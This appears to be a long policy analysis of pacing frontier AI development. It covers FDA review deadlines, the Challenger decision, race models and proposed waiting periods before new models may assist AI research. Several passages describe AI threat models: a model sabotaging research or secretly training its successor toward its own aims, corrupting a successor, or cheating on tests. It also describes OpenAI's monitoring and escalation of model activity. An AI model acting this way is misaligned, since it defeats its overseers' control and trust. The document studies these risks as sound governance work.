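The pressure for speed fell on the company at Boeing, but on the regulator in US drug review. Until 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and patients' groups and manufacturers complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, companies would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA would aim to finish 90% of reviews on time. It had six months for drugs that promised a significant improvement and twelve months for the rest. Congress reduced the twelve months to ten in 1997. If the agency missed its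 targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

The average FDA medication review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning (the FDA's most serious kind), and 3.3 times the odds of having a dosage form discontinued by the maker. These estimates were imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals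 ran from 1.3 to 27.8, and a few misclassified drugs could change the result a great deal.

FDA staff led by Clark Nardinelli replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and did not support the conclusion. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data and published new estimates, but maintained that approvals just before a deadline led to more safety problems.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data. They first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. For the most urgent drugs under the new law, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. The rate fell about twelvefold by the eighth month, after the deadline had passed. For ordinary drugs, approvals bunched in the twelfth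 month while the deadline was twelve months, and in the tenth after Congress moved it to ten. That shift is hard to explain except by the deadline.

They then studied the later safety record of 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning, and more safety alerts. The odds of a discontinued dosage form were only 1.5 times as high, which was not statistically significant, so that part of the 2008 result looks doubtful.

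The deadline might not have caused the extra problems. If reviewers approve simple drugs early and argue over difficult ones until time runs out, the drugs approved last will have more problems however well the reviewers work. Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing the deadline approvals with drugs approved at a similar stage of review before 1992, and the results were in the same direction. Their data on expert advisory meetings suggest that hurried reviewers shorten the final discussions, when they settle label warnings and risk-management plans.

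Regulators also rush when no law sets a date. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. An NBER summary of the same research, *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), reports that about 20% of all approvals come in the December surges. Officials apparently hurry to finish pending reviews before these dates, so removing a formal deadline would not remove all of the pressure.

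But slow reviews also kill patients who are waiting for a good drug. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson and three other economists, estimates that faster access under the Act saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It puts the loss at about 56,000 years, even if one blames the Act for all the harm from drugs that the FDA reviewed under it and later withdrew. That comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, but the gap is large. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

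Some of the gain probably came from having more reviewers, and fees could have paid for them without a strict deadline. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

A waiting period for an AI model also sets a deadline for its testers. This deadline can be harsher than the FDA's deadline for reviewing a drug, because a drug stays off the market if its review runs late, while an AI developer may be free to proceed once the waiting period ends, even if testing is unfinished.

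### The Challenger launch

Before each space shuttle flight, NASA's managers and contractors held a series of readiness reviews. People at every level had to certify that their part of the vehicle was safe, so an unresolved doubt was supposed to stop the launch.

The space shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. The designers had assumed that hot gas would never touch the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, studied the damage and decided the ring still had enough margin to be safe. When later flights brought more damage, they found reasons to accept that too. In 1985, after gas had burned through a main seal and begun to erode its backup, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights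 in a row.

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was below freezing. Cold rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the joints colder than 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, when gas had leaked badly. NASA's managers objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted them to wait until April. Thiokol's managers took a break of about half an hour to confer, then overruled their engineers and recommended launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

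Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger, told the presidential commission on the accident that the teleconference the night before had reversed the usual burden of proof. Those who wanted to launch normally had to show that it was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, and they didn't have enough evidence. When evidence is incomplete, as it nearly always is for a new hazard, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

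The engineers also had better evidence than they presented. They concentrated on the flights with damaged seals, and because one of those was in warm weather, temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission also looked at the undamaged flights and found that all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had shown damage or leaks, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, that pattern would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. Nobody made the comparison that night, with the launch already scheduled and a few hours left.

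The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected managers to have knowingly broken rules under pressure, but found from the records that they had mostly followed them. Each time the seals behaved in a way the design did not allow, engineers analysed the problem, classed it as an acceptable risk and recorded their reasons. The next decision started from the new standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By 1986 it had also weakened the engineers' case, because they had approved flights with damaged seals many times, and a sudden temperature limit seemed inconsistent with that record.

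A run of safe flights made the damage look more acceptable than it was. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's twenty-fifth. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would have been 38% (0.96^24). Nobody could tell from those 24 flights whether the shuttle was safe or would fail once in 25 flights.

Pressure still matters in Vaughan's account, but it works earlier and less visibly. NASA had justified the shuttle by promising frequent flights, and it was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites. Over the years, keeping to the schedule became part of what engineers and managers considered normal. A stricter rule or a heavier punishment might have stopped managers if they were gambling, but if the standard itself had moved, they needed someone who still compared each flight with the original design. AI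 companies write their own safety rules and have already revised them, so they could drift in the same way.

### A game between two developers

A simple game separates the incentive to skip a check from the habits and personalities in these histories. Two AI developers each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep a check or skip it. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3, in arbitrary units. If only one skips it, that developer gains a lead and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both skip it, neither gains a lead and each gets 2.

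Each developer that skips also adds an independent chance, r, of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The probability that both escape disaster is 1 − r if one skips and (1 − r)² if both do. The table gives the average result for one developer.

| This developer | The other keeps the check | The other skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the check | 3 | 1 − r |
| Skips it | 4(1 − r) | 2(1 − r)² |

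If the other developer keeps the check, skipping it is the better choice when 4(1 − r) > 3, which means r is below 0.25. If the other developer skips it, skipping is the better choice when 2(1 − r)² > 1 − r. Dividing both sides by 1 − r gives 2(1 − r) > 1, so r must be below 0.5.

When r is below 0.25, each developer therefore does better by skipping the check, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both skip the check at r = 0.1, each averages 1.62 instead of 3, and the chance of disaster is 19%. At r = 0.24, each averages less than 1.2 and the chance of disaster is 42%, yet neither would do better by being the only one to keep the check.

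Between 0.25 and 0.5, each developer does best by matching the other. Both keeping the check is stable because neither gains by skipping it first. Both skipping it is also stable, because a developer that went back to the check alone would fall behind and still face the risk from its rival. Above 0.5, keeping the check is always the better choice, because the danger added by skipping it outweighs any lead.

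In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. At r = 0.3, a developer does better to keep the check only if it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to keep it too. At r = 0.4, the threshold falls to 17%. Reliable evidence that a rival is complying can therefore be enough to keep a check in place when the danger is moderate. When r is below 0.25, such evidence makes no difference, because skipping the check is the better choice even if the rival is certain to comply.

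The developers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one believes that r is 0.1 and the other that it is 0.4, and each knows the other's view. The optimist will skip the check. The pessimist would otherwise have kept it, but expecting the optimist to skip, compares 0.6 for keeping it with 0.72 for skipping, and skips as well. If the pessimist is right about r, the chance of disaster is 64%.

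A large enough penalty can change the result. At r = 0.1, a developer gains 0.6 by skipping the check if its rival keeps it, and 0.72 if its rival also skips it. A penalty above 0.72 that was sure to be imposed would make keeping the check the better choice in either case. That is about a quarter of what each developer gets when both comply. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be twice as large. The record US fine for starting a merger before the waiting period ended was 0.4% of the deal's price.

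The game leaves out that real developers face this choice again with each generation of systems. If one developer skips the checks now, its rival may skip them next time, which gives both an extra reason to comply. But this threat no longer deters them if either expects a single lead to decide the contest.

### How other models of the race compare

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses a similar game in which two players each decide whether to start full RSI. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage d to both players. Because d is measured relative to the benefit, it can exceed 1.

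If the damage from two processes adds up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − d whatever the other does. A self-interested player therefore starts whenever d is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2d, which is worse than if neither had started when d is above 0.5. Conitzer works through three values of d. At 0.25, both players gain by starting. At 0.75, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both start and each loses 0.5. At 1.5, starting hurts even the player that does it, so neither should start.

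The result changes if the players' risks fully overlap. Suppose RSI either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no risk. With d = 1.5, neither player wants to start first, but once one has started, the other gains by starting too. Both starting and both refraining are therefore stable, as in the middle range of the two-developer game. That game has such a range because its risks partly overlap, since a second disaster cannot destroy what the first has already destroyed. Conitzer thinks the risks of RSI probably fall somewhere between full overlap and none.

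This analysis limits the common argument that a company may as well go ahead because its rivals will. The argument works only if the rivals will go ahead and joining them adds little danger. Where d is above 1 and the damage adds up, the argument fails even if a rival has already started.

Conitzer compares the overlapping case to two tenants who both light candles in a house that may be extremely flammable. It would be strange for them to start doing this, but they might come to it gradually. If they had always lit small candles and could suddenly buy only large ones, each might still expect the other to light one. AI developers have likewise grown used to everyone moving ahead with less dangerous systems. Like the shuttle engineers, they could keep an old habit after it has stopped being safe. Conitzer notes that in practice there may be no single moment of decision, but that people could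 create one by drawing a clear red line. A checkpoint can serve as that line.

These games don't help anyone estimate the risk. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which full RSI would make sense. Its members had such different outcomes in mind that their proposals ranged from fixing security holes to stopping an AI from sending probes across the universe. Developers that disagree this much about the danger are in the same position as the optimist and the pessimist.

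In an older model, developers choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, and a team's score is its capability minus s, so being more careful lowers its chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

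In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal:

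s = μ/(en)

In the model, μ measures how much skill matters to winning relative to recklessness, e (enmity) measures how much teams mind losing to each other, and n is the number of teams. Teams take every precaution if μ is at least e × n. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they have no reason to cut safety and the risk falls to zero. The risk also falls as μ rises, because recklessness then does less to help a team win.

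In this model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in the two-developer game, each developer that skips a check adds danger. Safety also declines gradually here, as each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others. This is closer to what happened with the shuttle's seals than a single choice to keep or skip a check.

Most surprisingly, knowing more about teams' capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, there is no risk if nobody knows any team's capability. If each team knows only its own, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up. If everyone knows everyone's, the risk is 42%, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find some exceptions when enmity is low and skill matters little, but ignorance of all capabilities is never riskier than the alternatives.

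This is compatible with the two-developer game, in which knowing whether a rival is keeping a check can hold the check in place. The harmful knowledge in the race model is how close the rival is to winning. An inspector trusted by both sides could confirm that each had completed its waiting period without telling either how good the other's AI system was.

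## Waiting periods proposed and adopted for AI development

Rivals can confirm that each has kept a waiting period only if the rule specifies which models it covers, when the wait begins, what staff may not do during it, what is exempt, and who may change the rule. Anthropic adopted such a rule for itself in late 2026, while others designed waiting periods that a government could impose.

### Anthropic's 14 days

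Amodei announced Anthropic's waiting period on 30 November 2026, in the second of two essays on pacing. In the passage Häggström quotes, the period applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". For the first 14 days after training such a model, the company will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff may use it for other purposes from the first day, such as testing it or having it search for security holes.

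Two of these terms are imprecise. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text and other data, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. They may keep adjusting the model after it has become useful, so the end of training can be hard to date. Whether a modest upgrade advances the frontier is also a matter of judgement. Anthropic decides both points itself and can change the rule at any time. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

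Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. The Straits Times attributes the short wait partly to pressure from investors, since Anthropic had listed its shares only that month. The shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors did not object.

### A longer wait set by law

Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Under the proposal, a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, a position that Mowshowitz (2026) supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. On that principle, a state could require a longer wait than Congress did.

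The two waits differ in wording as well as length. Anthropic's rule covers research *aimed* at improving capabilities, while the legal version would forbid using the model to *enhance* them. Suppose a safety team uses a new model to find out why models cheat on tests, and the remedy also makes the next model a better programmer. Anthropic's rule allows that work because of its purpose, but the legal version, read literally, might forbid it because of its effect. Legislators would have to choose which wording to use.

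Amodei calls the legal wait a control rod for the loop, as quoted in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The comparison suits the legal wait better than Anthropic's own wait, because an agency could lengthen the legal one in response to what testers found, much as reactor operators move the rods. Gould and Bostock object that the delay in their title, about four months, falls far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in his first essay pacing might gain. Their objection applies to a wait that stays at 60 days, and Amodei's proposed law would also limit the pace of frontier development by other means.

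### Nine months

In August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several options for domestic regulation. Under one of them, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research and development. The nine-month figure is the group's best guess, which it would be willing to change.

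If this rule had applied on 1 December 2026, Anthropic's researchers could have used only models trained by 1 March. A METR chart that Brinton uses in *If it's not safe for the public* shows an early version of Mythos Preview reaching most employees in late February, so that would have been about the newest model they could use. Under the 14-day rule, they could have used anything trained by mid-November.

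The AI Futures Project worries that a sufficiently capable model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to serve the model's own aims. A nine-month wait would delay that opportunity. It would probably also reverse the usual order of access, because a company could sell a new model months before using it in research. The public would then see what the model could do before it helped build anything stronger. The group also makes the political argument that people who doubt AI will speed up research much should expect the rule to slow progress very little.

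The group projects that a nine-month wait would allow faster progress at low capability levels, and slower progress at high ones, than limits on computing power would. This is an advantage if, as the group believes, extra time is most valuable late in the process, when the danger is greater and the available models are more useful for safety research.

Enforcement would require auditors to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do with some practice. Ideally the rule would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but the group would drop these exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. A variant replaces the age limit, which elifland and romeo call a lag, with a ceiling on capability, which they call a freeze. Under a lag, better models keep becoming available as they age, whereas a freeze holds until somebody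 raises the ceiling.

### When the clock starts

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, pays more attention to the clock. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact numbers that make up a saved copy of the model. The clock would start when the auditor received it. Any later change to the model would produce a different fingerprint, so the developer could not test one version and use another unnoticed.

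The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults of more capable models take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together. It would block all internal use except safety testing, so it is stricter than Anthropic's rule while it lasts. The developer could still train the model, because annawang fears that a ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer saved copies for testing. In an emergency, an auditor could release one named copy early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

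| | Anthropic's experiment | Amodei's legal wait | annawang | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | About nine months |
| Models covered | Those that advance the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Those substantially more capable than the last to complete a wait | All models used in AI research |
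| Clock starts | End of training | End of training | Auditor receives the fingerprint | End of training |
| Forbidden | Capability research | Improving future frontier models | Internal use | AI research and development |
| Exempt | Other uses, including safety and security | Other uses | Safety testing, emergencies | Ideally testing, monitoring and safety research |
| Who may change it | Anthropic | An agency could lengthen it | A legislature | The government |

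The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model may help build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the reasoning. Releasing a powerful model is risky, but using it to build a stronger one is riskier, so a developer that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model should not use it to build a stronger one. Brinton proposes a simpler rule with no fixed wait, under which companies could use only publicly released models in their research. Brinton concedes that this would not be enough by itself to pace development.

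In November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improved. Under Patel's rule or Brinton's, it could not have used those models in research either. But either rule would also give a developer in that position a new reason to release a dangerous model early, to start the waiting period or lift the ban. A release rule would therefore need its own safety test, because a model that helps criminals break into hospitals can do lasting harm even if it never contributes to AI research.

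### Routine automation and RSI

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. It runs from routine tasks that AI companies have given to models for years, such as writing code to filter training data, to full RSI, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. He offers the waiting period as a principled way to draw a line between them.

A waiting period restricts a model according to its age, not the work it does. With a 60-day wait, a ten-day-old model could not write even a routine data filter for the next frontier model, but from day 61 the wait would no longer prevent it from designing its whole successor without human help. A waiting period therefore slows full recursive self-improvement but does not ban it, since a ban would have to describe the forbidden activity.

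In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The configuration matters because the same task can be harmless in one arrangement and worrying in another. An engineer might ask a model for a data filter, read the code and decide whether to use it. Or a model might decide that the filter is needed, write it, start a training run and judge the result, after which another model takes over. The code could be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart a regulator would have to know who chose the goal, who checked the work, and how many steps passed without a person's decision.

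Inspectors can check a model's age from a date and a fingerprint, but they would need detailed records to check how people and models shared the work. The nine-month rule avoids this difficulty by forbidding any assistance from a new model, but engineers then lose its help even with harmless chores. A law could combine the two approaches, with a short wait for supervised work and a longer one, or a ban, for work that models direct themselves.

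### Limits on computing power and on risk

The AI Futures Project's main alternative to the nine-month rule lets developers use their newest models but limits the computing power available for research. A company might have to devote at least 70% of its computing power to running models for outside customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities, by about as much as devoting another 5% to capability research would.

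Auditors know far less than the company about its research, so publication is meant to spare them from having to separate safety research from capability research. A company that used the published share for capability research would pay for all of it and then give the results to its competitors. But a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share only if the work seemed to improve safety more than capability.

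To protect the customers' share, the group would also forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Otherwise a company could sell computing time to a friendly firm, have it produce training data with the newest model, and buy the data back. The group suggests raising the customers' share to 100% as a stopgap, which would pause frontier development because companies could train nothing new.

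elifland and romeo rate limits on computing power as about equal to lags and freezes, or slightly better. They consider the difference small enough that campaigners should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

The AI Futures Project thinks the best option, if a government could run it well, would be a limit on risk. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a set level, such as 1% a month. A company could then move faster by making its work safer. If it caught a model trying to corrupt its successor, it would have a reason to withdraw that model, whereas a limit on computing power would let it keep working with the model, but more slowly.

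The 1% comes from an example with three companies, in which the chance of an AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% under the ceiling. If each company runs an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.99^54, or 58%, close to the roughly 60% implied by the group's figure. If the slowdown stretches the same progress over three years, that chance falls to 34%, so a longer slowdown needs a lower monthly ceiling to keep the total risk the same. The group calls even 1% enormously high and compares it with the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft, one in a billion per flight hour. Spread over the hours of a month, 1% is nearly 14,000 times that limit.

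Assessors cannot measure such a risk the way inspectors measure age or computing power. The group expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and it warns that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked. The US drug review and the certification of the 737 MAX are reasons to take seriously both the pressure on reviewers and their dependence on the company's information. A fixed waiting period is cruder, but it does not depend on anyone's estimate of the danger.

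### Pauses called by judgement

A fixed waiting period applies whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. By contrast, two companies slowed down in 2026 because they judged that their safeguards were not good enough, and each would decide for itself when to resume.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, this meant slowing work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Because OpenAI slowed down without proof that the abilities existed, the burden of proof was on those who wanted to go ahead, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it was on those who wanted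 to delay.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold while staff used smaller runs to look for more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI was responding both to Astra and to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It calls the attack the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Most research and product work continued, so eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes a targeted slowdown, not a freeze.

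OpenAI used the time to isolate programs written by its models from the internet and from its other systems, so that a break-in at one point would not give access to the rest. It moved safety work into the new environments first, and much of the work on Astra had to wait. It also extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring, which continues after the pause, adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

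Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety and security work was not far enough along by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads.

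The company also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number alone does not show how serious the issues were, but engineers had specific problems to fix, unlike investors waiting out a trading halt. If the transferred senior staff stay in their new jobs, the transfers may slow capability research for longer than the postponement itself.

A discretionary pause can begin when a fault appears and last until it is fixed, but the company that loses money from the delay decides whether the fault is serious and when it has been fixed. A fixed waiting period leaves less room for argument about when it should begin, but it may end before the repairs are finished. The two work better together, and Anthropic now has both, although its managers control both.

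### Whether one company should slow down alone

Amodei rejects a general stop as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

Amodei bases his case for acting first, but only to a limited extent, on what he calls a Race to the Top, in which one company adopts a good practice and competition pushes others to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He thinks this works best for the leading company, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

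Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate as the ones rivals should race to meet. He points out that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Amodei accepts that a company can influence others from second place, and Mowshowitz concludes from this that a company need not lead in capability to lead in safety.

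Häggström objects on moral grounds to Anthropic's unwillingness to adopt the 60-to-90-day wait unless its competitors do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world has an unconditional duty to delay or avoid doing so. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the lower speed from 50 to 85.

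The blogger Scott Alexander defended the opposite view in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the position that safety-minded companies should stop, and their employees resign, even if others carry on. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises and criticises his argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it will probably not happen. In that case, he argues, the world needs Plan C, in which the companies most concerned about safety use their lead to make AI safe. If those companies have already stopped, less careful ones will be ahead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, adds that caution takes resources, which a company needs a lead to spare.

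Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may fail and that somebody should prepare for that, but he doubts that resignations and public warnings harm Plan C as much as Alexander fears. Someone who leaves a company and explains why may help bring about a global pause and make the remaining companies more careful.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that Plan C amounts in practice to racing. Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applies a test he learned partly from Alexander's earlier essays: treat others in a way that would make the world better if everybody did the same. He argues that Plan C fails this test because people on every side of a race can sincerely believe they are the responsible ones, and if they all follow the plan, they all accelerate. Alexander answered, in a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that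 his second choice after a general pause is for the most safety-minded companies to agree on a pause among themselves, though he accepts that they might fail to do so.

Buterin's test is strongest against a developer that overestimates how careful it is, as the optimist does in the game with two developers. Alexander's argument is stronger when a rival really is more reckless and will not follow another developer's example. Neither can show which situation the leading companies are in. A pause that ends if no other company joins would provide some evidence. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander has no good answer to this kind of pause. The company would stop capability research on terms that suited its own teams and move the staff to alignment and products. Irving admits that the company would have to judge ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions,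 which companies are not used to doing.

Lifland recommends a similar course for the United States. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

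Much of this dispute concerns a complete stop, but a waiting period would delay a company far less. Amodei notes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the earlier illustration, a 60-day wait causes a delay of about 100 days over four generations. If only one company waited, it could therefore lose its whole lead, so Amodei has a reason not to promise the wait indefinitely. But in the same illustration, a 60-day wait for a single generation causes a delay of only about 30 days, less than the six weeks by which Anthropic has already postponed its next training run. The company could try the longer wait once, on Irving's terms, and drop it if no rival followed.

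## Who can stop a training run or an internal use

OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026 because their own managers wanted to. If the managers had wanted to continue, almost nobody outside the companies could have stopped them. Several bodies now examine frontier models, but most can only advise the decision-makers or publish their findings. The few with legal power to block a model can mainly block its sale, not its use in research.

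### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version of a document first published in 2023. In the first version, the company promised to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind them. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. However, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's share of the extra risk would be small. The company would then have to admit the overall danger and press the US government to act. The May 2025 version allowed interim measures when the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately.

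In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

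An appendix still contains two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their precautions before it proceeds.

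These conditions leave out a close race against a careless rival, the case that worried people most when the company made its original promise. The first commitment is weaker than it looks because no leading company is far ahead of the others. The second has some value because, in the earlier game between two developers, a promise to match a careful rival can keep a check in place when the danger is moderate.

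Anthropic has added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. It used that freedom when it postponed its next training run. But if it chooses not to pause, outsiders can't accuse it of breaking a promise, as they could have under the old one.

### What happens at Anthropic's research threshold

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second test is the doubling of progress described earlier, or two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, a model's effective resources grow 9-fold, and doubled progress would make that 81-fold.

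A July 2026 revision narrowed this second test. Suppose a chip shortage halved the pace of progress and AI doubled it again. The overall pace would be unchanged, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic RSI, and Anthropic reasons that the two effects might instead keep cancelling out. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

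Anthropic had trouble with the previous threshold too. In February, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it wanted (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it replaced the policy. It gave a different reason for doing so, and the timing does not show that this difficulty led to the change.

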